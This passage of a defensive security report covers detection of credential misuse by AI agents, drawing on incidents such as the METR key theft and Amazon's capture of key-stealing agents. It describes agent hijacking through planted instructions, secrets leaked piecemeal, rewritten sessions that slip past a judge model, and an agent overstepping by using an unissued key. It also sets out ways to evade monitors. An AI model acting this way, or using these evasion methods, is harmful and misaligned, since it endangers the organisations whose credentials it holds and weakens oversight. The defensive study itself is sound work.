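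The legitimate users also differ. Javed and Paxson found and removed scripts before measuring how often people fail to log in, but an organisation that monitors agents has only the kind of traffic they removed.

A velocity check could still work against a distributed attack if it counted first-time resource accesses across all agents. Suppose an organisation's agents make 100,000 requests a day, about 100 of them to resources the requesting agent has never used. If those events are independent, the standard deviation is about 10. A thief who used 50 stolen keys to open one unfamiliar resource each would raise the total to about 150, five standard deviations above normal, but would add only one to each affected agent's own count. A software update could also raise the total, so the defender would need the deployment record here too. Nobody appears to have published a test of this count on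 agents.

A defender can also look for what the scattered requests have in common. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr reasoned that attackers who spread password guessing over many machines probably run the same software on all of them, so recognising the software can connect the machines. That could work for an agent framework too, unless the attacker uses a library that legitimate agents also use.

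### The METR key

A thief used METR's model key for three weeks at about $29,000 a day, in an attack that was neither slow nor distributed. METR (2026) explains how the theft happened and why nobody noticed.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server with a dashboard meant to require a Google sign-in. Its software, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the sign-in check. METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of new websites for names connected with AI agents. After getting a key from one of the agents, the attacker also added an SSH key to the server to be able to return later.

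METR gives three reasons for missing the misuse:

- METR regularly runs evaluations that use huge amounts of model output, so staff were used to high volumes and to unexplained rate-limit errors.
- The internal usage dashboard didn't show every user the requests that the model developer had refused for exceeding a rate limit.
- The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to attract attention, and no way to set a spending limit on the key.

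The first reason is an extreme case of the busy-credential problem. METR staff eventually saw a large increase in usage, but had to work out that it was not part of an evaluation. METR has not published its normal usage, so the following figures are invented. If daily usage normally varied with a standard deviation of $29,000, the theft raised each day's usage by one standard deviation, and a check on single days would often have missed it. CUSUM, set for one false alarm a year, would have caught it in about ten days and saved roughly half of the credits.

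A list of planned evaluations might have worked faster, because staff could have subtracted each evaluation's expected usage and investigated the rest. METR has since added spending alerts where the provider allows them, started monitoring for unusual key use, and reduced the number of meaningless alerts.

The same theft is much easier to see on an account that normally has little usage. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes misuse of a small developer's key over two days. The thief used about $41,000 a day, more than METR's thief, and the bill grew to about 450 times its original size, an increase that almost any spending limit would have caught.

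### Stolen keys in a shared pool

The AI agents that Amazon's decoys recorded in October and November 2026 spread their language model use across keys stolen from many owners. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, agents running on ARTEX looked for AI applications exposed to the internet and extracted the model keys stored in them. They tested each key and added the working ones to a pool. The agents used this pool to pay for the language model that ran them, including while they searched for more keys.

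The agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily broken into all of them. Neither Amazon's published summary nor Cybernews explains why the owners of the keys missed the misuse. Pooling is probably part of the reason. If a bill of $3,000 a day were split evenly across 300 keys, each owner would pay an extra $10 a day. The small developer with a $180 bill might notice that within a few days, but a company that spends thousands a day on models probably wouldn't.

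The model provider is in a better position because it can see all the keys customers use with its service. If 300 unrelated customers suddenly send prompts with the same instructions, the provider can connect them even though no single count is unusual. A pool of keys for several providers would weaken this check, since each provider would see only part of the traffic.

Amazon discovered the operation through decoy servers disguised as services for reaching language models, without counting anything. The agents sent the servers requests that contained their working memory. Cybernews reports that the campaign began on 3 October, but CJ Moses of Amazon gives that date only for the first captured requests, so the agents could have been active earlier.

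An attacker who spreads out the work can also act quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six cloud machines that stole 53 fake Amazon credentials from decoy servers over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the attacker tried the credential on the cheapest model that Amazon's Bedrock service offers. On a real key in daily use, a first test like this might add only one request to the day's count, so even a fast attacker can go unnoticed while checking which keys work.

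### What patience costs the attacker

The most obvious drawback of a patient attack is the time it takes. A thief who has to request 5,000 files individually would need 83 minutes at one request a second, but 208 days at one an hour. On a credential with 20 normal uses an hour, a well-tuned CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 180 hours, when the slow thief would have less than 4% of the files.

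The credential has to keep working for those 208 days. It could expire, the owner could replace it on schedule, or the project could end. Suppose the thief has a 5% chance of losing access each day. The chance of keeping it for 30 days is then 21%, and for 208 days about 1 in 43,000. The fast thief faces the same risk for less than an hour and a half.

A longer intrusion also gives people more chances to find it by accident. Barracuda learned of its breach partly because an engineer noticed odd activity on their own account. METR, which faced a separate campaign of automated probing in May 2026, first learned from a tip that it was a target.

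How much these drawbacks matter depends heavily on what the thief wants. A thief who steals a model key for its computing power needs to make many requests, so misuse that is too small to detect may not be worth the effort. A thief who wants one database password may need only a few requests and can wait a week between them with little loss. Patient misuse is therefore a greater danger for credentials that lead to valuable secrets than for those that only run up a bill.

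Working slowly also used to limit the number of victims, because a human attacker has to remember what they have found in each company's systems and can manage only a few companies at a time.

### Do cheap agents make patience cheaper?

AI agents probably reduce this last cost the most. Software can keep track of a thousand intrusions, and the attacker pays no wages while it waits. The attackers in Amazon's case did not pay for the models they used either. Using credentials only once an hour at each of 1,000 organisations still adds up to 24,000 uses a day.

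Agents also make it easier to spread an attack out. The agents in the six-hour campaign that Google described changed addresses by themselves. Biometric Update reports that Google also found another attacker's server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets and an automated system for organising and checking them. The average advertised price of an AI-related account more than doubled during 2026, which should hurt attackers who buy their credentials more than those whose agents steal them.

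Attackers who use agents still face other limits. An agent can't make a credential last longer, and having more victims increases the risk of discovery. If each of 1,000 victims had a 1% chance of noticing the misuse in a given week, about ten would notice that week. One report could expose the addresses and software the attacker used against all the others.

So far, attackers seem to have used agents mainly to work faster and reach more targets. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quotes Moses on an attacker who used commercial AI services and moved on from well-defended targets to easier ones "rather than persisting". The attacker who stole the planted credentials waited less than ten seconds. Both cases suggest that attackers have had little need for patience because there are so many weak targets.

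Patient agents are harder to find, though, and people were running slow attacks before agents could help them. For example, the network that supplied Storm-0940 with passwords worked slowly. Agents could make slow attacks practical for many more attackers, particularly if better defences leave fewer easy targets.

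## What limits or exposes misuse at a normal rate

If a thief adds one request an hour to a busy credential, even a well-tuned velocity check can take more than a week to raise an alarm. Some other defences work even when the request count is normal, either by limiting how much a stolen credential can do or by detecting a kind of use that is rare for a legitimate agent.

### Credentials that run out

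Suppose an access token lasts 8 hours. A thief who uses it once an hour gets at most about 8 uses before it expires, compared with about 180 before the tuned CUSUM would raise an alarm. Taking 5,000 files at that pace would require stealing 625 tokens.

The short lifetime does much less against a fast thief, who could make 28,800 requests in 8 hours at one a second. A velocity check limits the rate of use, and because the access token expires after 8 hours, it also limits the total. The earlier token bucket, which holds 40 uses and refills at 20 an hour, allows at most 40 + 20 × 8 = 200 uses of one access token, including the agent's own.

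A service can also cap the total directly, by limiting each access token to 200 uses. An agent that averages 20 uses an hour needs about 160 over a token's 8-hour life. If its uses follow a Poisson distribution, about one token in 1,000 runs out early, which means about three interruptions a day for 1,000 agents that each use three tokens a day. The agent typically leaves about 40 uses for a thief. A bursty agent with the same average would need a limit of about 310 to be interrupted as rarely, which would leave a thief about 150.

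A stolen renewal credential, such as a client secret or an OAuth refresh token, removes most of the protection that short-lived access tokens provide. A thief can exchange it for 90 eight-hour access tokens over 30 days and use them 720 times at one use an hour, adding only three renewal sign-ins a day. The agent in the Key Vault case stole a client secret, so a shorter token lifetime would not have kept it out for long.

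There are several ways to limit renewal:

- The renewal credential can have its own end date. If the owner has to approve a new one every week, the slow thief gets at most 168 uses.
- The service can attach the budget to the renewal credential, so that the count carries over from one access token to the next.
- The service can replace the renewal credential at every exchange and cancel the old one. If the thief and the agent hold copies of the same credential, whichever uses it second gets refused, and that one refusal is evidence of copying.

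The last method fails if the agent is idle, because then only the thief is renewing the credentials. None of these methods removes a hijacked agent, because it renews its credentials normally, but a budget still limits how much it can do.

### Credentials that work on only one machine

A service can also tie each access token to a private key on the agent's machine and reject any request without a signature from that key. An attacker who copies only the token then cannot use it at any request rate. If AI model providers had required this, attackers could not have used the stolen model keys that Amazon found.

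Ganesan's Agent Authenticator applies the idea to agents. It is a separate program that holds the keys, and it works as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a different private key for each service and keeps it in secure hardware, where the language model can't read it.
2. A person signs a "mandate" that identifies the key and lists the services and actions the agent may use and when the permission ends. The person signs with a passkey, a sign-in key kept on their own device.
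3. When the agent signs in, the service sends a fresh challenge. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the challenge together with the service's address.
4. The service verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived access token tied to the key.

The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live network connection, so an attacker who tricks the model into contacting a fake service gets no signature that works at the real one. Each signature also includes a counter that must rise with each signature. If the counter repeats or falls, the service revokes the key because somebody may have cloned it.

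Binding doesn't stop a hijacked agent on its own machine. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for the invoice agent to read one extra customer record an hour. The agent requests a sign-in to the customer database, and the authenticator grants it because the mandate allows it. The key, the machine and the permission are all genuine. Ganesan accepts that an attacker in this position can still misuse any service the mandate permits. A narrower mandate reduces the damage, and the person can require fresh approval for risky actions.

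Malicious code on the same machine is a partial exception. It can't copy the key, but it can request signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator rejects requests from programs it didn't launch. However, this check runs in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked the s1ngularity theft, because the infected machines would have held no readable credentials, but would only have contained the GitHub hijacking, by restricting the agent to named repositories. Ganesan has not built a full version or measured how well it works. Services that support none of the required standards would still issue ordinary tokens that anyone who obtains them can use.

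The authenticator would also improve velocity checks. It records every action it signs or refuses, along with the agent and the person who approved the mandate. A defender could count each agent's actions from those records, even when a service keeps poor logs.

### A sign-in or resource of the wrong kind

Some events are suspicious even if they happen only once. Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* describes a rule that triggers an alert when an agent in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry signs in with a client secret. These agents should use certificates or credentials from another trusted system instead. A thief who adds a secret and uses it only once a week would trigger the alert at the first sign-in.

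The rule would miss a hijacked agent or a thief who steals the expected type of credential. It could raise a false alarm if a developer set up an agent with a secret for convenience. Datadog gives no detection or false alarm rates.

A first visit to a resource is a broader signal, and Microsoft's agent detections include one for unfamiliar resources. It can reveal all three kinds of misuse if the attacker or agent goes beyond the resources it usually uses. But legitimate users also visit new resources. Using logins at the storage company Dropbox, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Hopper* that alerting on every connection with no recent precedent would have produced more than 1,600 alarms a month. Legitimate causes included employees returning from holiday, covering for colleagues and repairing machines they rarely used.

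### Unusual paths between systems

Hopper, a detector built by Ho and colleagues, analyzes sequences of logins. An attacker who breaks into one employee's computer often has to find another person's credentials before reaching anything valuable. The attacker therefore tends to switch to someone else's credentials and reach a machine that the first employee doesn't normally use.

For each login, Hopper searches the previous 24 hours for logins that could have led to it. Suppose Alice's computer logs in to a server, and the server then logs in to a password store as Bob. If Bob hasn't used the server that day, somebody must have switched credentials. Hopper raises an alarm if Alice has not visited the password store in the past month.

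If Bob was also on the server, the login could be his own. In that case, Hopper scores how rare each part of the path is and raises an alarm only if the path is as suspicious as the worst ones of the past 30 days. Its budget is about five such alarms a day.

Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on 784 million logins from 15 months in 2019 and 2020. They added 326 simulated attacks to the data, which already contained one by Dropbox's own security testers. Hopper caught 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier detector raised about 70 false alarms a day when it caught as many attacks.

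Nine of the 18 missed attacks had wrong information in the login records. The other nine followed routes that legitimate users had often taken. But such routes don't always exist. Thirty-seven of the 50 employees whose computers served as starting points had no well-hidden route to a high-value server.

Hopper doesn't count logins per hour, so an attacker gains nothing by making fewer of them. Waiting can still help the attacker, because Hopper doesn't connect logins more than 24 hours apart. Malicious software could wait on a server for a day, then act just after another user logs in, and its activity would look like that user's. Extending the period to 48 hours lowered the detection rate to 89.9%, with about the same number of false alarms.

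These results may not fully apply to agents. Hopper is designed on the assumption that a person is carrying out the attack, and it removes routine automated logins before looking for paths. About 30 automated connections accounted for more than 16 million logins. It also ignores many single logins to service accounts. An organisation that copied these filters could exclude the agents it wanted to watch.

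The idea still applies to some attacks on agents' credentials. Each switch of credentials in the Barracuda intrusion might have looked ordinary by itself, but few legitimate programs would have made the same sequence of switches. Detecting that sequence would require logs from all the systems involved.

Later research gives reason to doubt the accuracy figures in this field. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, retested three widely cited detectors, though not Hopper. Earlier tests had left out many harmless events, including those of users unaffected by the attack. A real defender can't leave these events out, because nobody knows in advance which users are safe.

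On data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the best detector's average precision fell from 32% to 0.09%. Average precision is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all detection rates. At 0.09%, only about one alarm in 1,100 was real on average. The data contained 702 malicious events among 370 million, so this is another case of the base-rate problem. Hopper also discards most logins, but its filters don't depend on knowing who the attacker is. Hopper's main weakness as evidence is that it was tested at one company, almost entirely against simulated attacks.

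### Planted credentials

A honeytoken is a planted credential that has no legitimate use. The owner might put a fake cloud key in a configuration file and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. A single attempt sets off the alarm, so detection doesn't depend on the attacker's pace.

The chance of catching a thief depends on how many credentials are real. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for an attacker who picks one credential at random:

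chance of detection = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *k* is the number of planted credentials, *m* is the number of real ones, and *β* is the chance that the detector misses a planted one. With two planted credentials, ten real ones and a perfect detector, a thief who tries one credential has a 17% chance of being caught. A thief who tries three has a 45% chance, whether the attempts take a minute or three weeks. The attacker in the Barracuda intrusion used each stored secret to get further, so a planted one might well have revealed the attack.

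The formula fails if the attacker can tell which credentials are real, for example because a nearby file shows which key the database uses. An attacker who already has a working key may also have no reason to try another.

### Where to plant a credential, and how real it must look

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoy placement by having small language models attack a mock records service. In the first test, the service leaked a real key, and there were decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a planted key. In both runs, the attacking agent used the real key, exported the records and ignored the decoys, because it had no reason to explore once it had what it needed.

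Ghifiardi then put the planted key where the real one had been and compared three arrangements, with 20 sessions each.

| What the agent found | Sessions with records stolen | Sessions with the agent blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the leak was closed | 0 | 0 |
| A planted key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts. The planted key prevented no additional thefts, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. A defender should therefore fix the leak first and then consider leaving a planted credential in its place. The agents in the experiment were told where to look, so the result probably overstates how often an attacker would find the planted key.

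Legitimate agents can also trigger a honeytoken. In a later test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the page with the planted key, used that one instead and lost its access. As a way to find intruders, the honeytoken had raised a false alarm, but it had also caught an agent exceeding its authority by using a credential that nobody had given it. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the test.

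Attackers may also recognise a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attack agents skip machines they suspect are traps. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tried to make planted credentials more convincing by using the organisation's domain, service names and cloud region. These credentials scored 0.78 for believability on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for credentials made from generic templates.

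Weinberg also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6% to 100%, but no people took part. A program calculated the score, largely by checking for generic phrases and the organisation's own terms. The generator had put in those terms, so a high score was almost inevitable. Matching local names is sensible, but this test doesn't show that doing so fools attackers.

### Adding up small leaks

Chauhan and Revankar studied an agent that reveals credentials in its written answers, for example after reading a malicious instruction on a web page. They placed honeytokens in the text the model could read and scanned its answers for them. On a small set of scenarios, the detector found 99% of single leaked honeytokens and raised no false alarms.

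The scanner for planted credentials did much worse on a broader set of attacks, detecting only 30%, again with no false alarms. It can miss a credential that the agent has encoded or paraphrased, and it can't detect an attack that takes only real credentials. Adding other detectors, including one that examines the model's internal activity, raised the detection rate to 94%, with 1.8% false alarms. Users of most commercial models can't see that internal activity.

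An agent can also leak a credential a few characters at a time. Chauhan and Revankar's monitor estimates how many bits each answer reveals about the secret and keeps a running total for the conversation. It blocks the answer when the total reaches a budget of 10 bits. Like CUSUM, it catches small leaks that add up. One answer can score at most 4.09 bits, so reaching the budget takes at least three answers.

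They tested this on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret.

| Method | Conversations detected |
|---|---|
| Search for the credential's exact text | 0% |
| Planted credentials | 6% |
| A safety model that judges each turn | 12% |
| Running total | 90% |

The running total blocked the leak around the ninth turn and blocked nothing legitimate. Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary because the test was small and they wrote it themselves. The score is an estimate, so it can't guarantee that less than 10 bits have leaked. The monitor missed attacks that ended early, and an attacker could reset the total by starting a new conversation.

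The monitor also checks only the agent's written answers, but many agents use credentials mainly in calls to software tools. It therefore would not detect a hijacked agent that sends a password to an attacker's server through a tool.

### Linking sessions over weeks

A defender has to link sessions to stop an attacker from resetting the total. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. In one of its attacks, a user asks an agent about its data sources, then has it read a configuration file, summarise the file and send the summary to an outside address. Each step takes place in a separate session and could be ordinary work.

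The benchmark has 26 attacks, one of each type, and 28 harmless cases. Half the harmless cases resemble attacks, for example a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. Azarafrooz also made a harder version, in which a language model rewrote suspicious sessions to look innocent but kept details such as file names and web addresses.

A different language model then looked for attacks by judging each session separately, reading the full history at once, or reading up to 50 of the most surprising messages.

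| What the model read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Rewritten attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The full history | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The short list | 25 | 19 | 3 |

A model that read all the sessions together was no better at catching the rewritten attacks than one that judged each session separately. The longest history took up less than 15% of what the model could read, but the few malicious messages were lost among the harmless ones. Similarly, adding up counts across 100 credentials makes misuse harder to detect when a thief has only ten of them, because normal use of the other 90 obscures it.

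An attacker whose messages are bland enough will not appear on the short list. This is apparently why the list missed an attack that the full history revealed, in which the attacker moved between identities.

These results can guide design, but they don't predict detection rates. The conversations are synthetic, all the models came from one company, and Azarafrooz warns that with so few cases the differences are not statistically reliable. The benchmark also uses prompts rather than sign-in logs. The short list's three false alarms all came from the 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks, and that 21% rate is too high for suspending agents automatically.

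A simpler method might work on sign-in logs. The defender keeps a permanent list of the resources each agent has used and counts additions over months. If an agent normally adds one resource a month and a thief adds two a week, then in two months the list grows by about 19 resources instead of two. This is still a velocity check, but it counts a rare event over a long window. It would fail against a thief who needs at most one new resource.

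### Which measures cover which misuse

The measures differ most in how they handle a hijacked agent, because it has the right credential and runs on the right machine.

| Measure | Stolen credential | Hijacked agent | Agent that oversteps | What a velocity check adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Limits use, unless the thief can renew | Little effect | Little effect | Limits fast use before expiry |
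| Total-use budget | Limits total use | Limits total use | Limits total use | Gives a warning before the budget runs out |
| Credential bound to a key | Stops use of a copied token | No effect within its permissions | Stops use of a bound token it finds elsewhere | Limits how often an agent uses its own permissions |
| Unexpected credential type | Detects the wrong type at first use | No effect | Detects use of the wrong type | Little, since one use is enough |
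| New resource or unusual path | Detects exploration | Detects a change of target | Detects a change of target | Counts new resources across agents or over months |
| Honeytoken | Detects a thief who tries it | Detects an agent that takes it | Detects an agent that takes it | Nothing, since one use is enough |
| Linked sessions | Untested on sign-in logs | Detects some attacks spread over sessions | Untested | Helps choose which sessions to examine |
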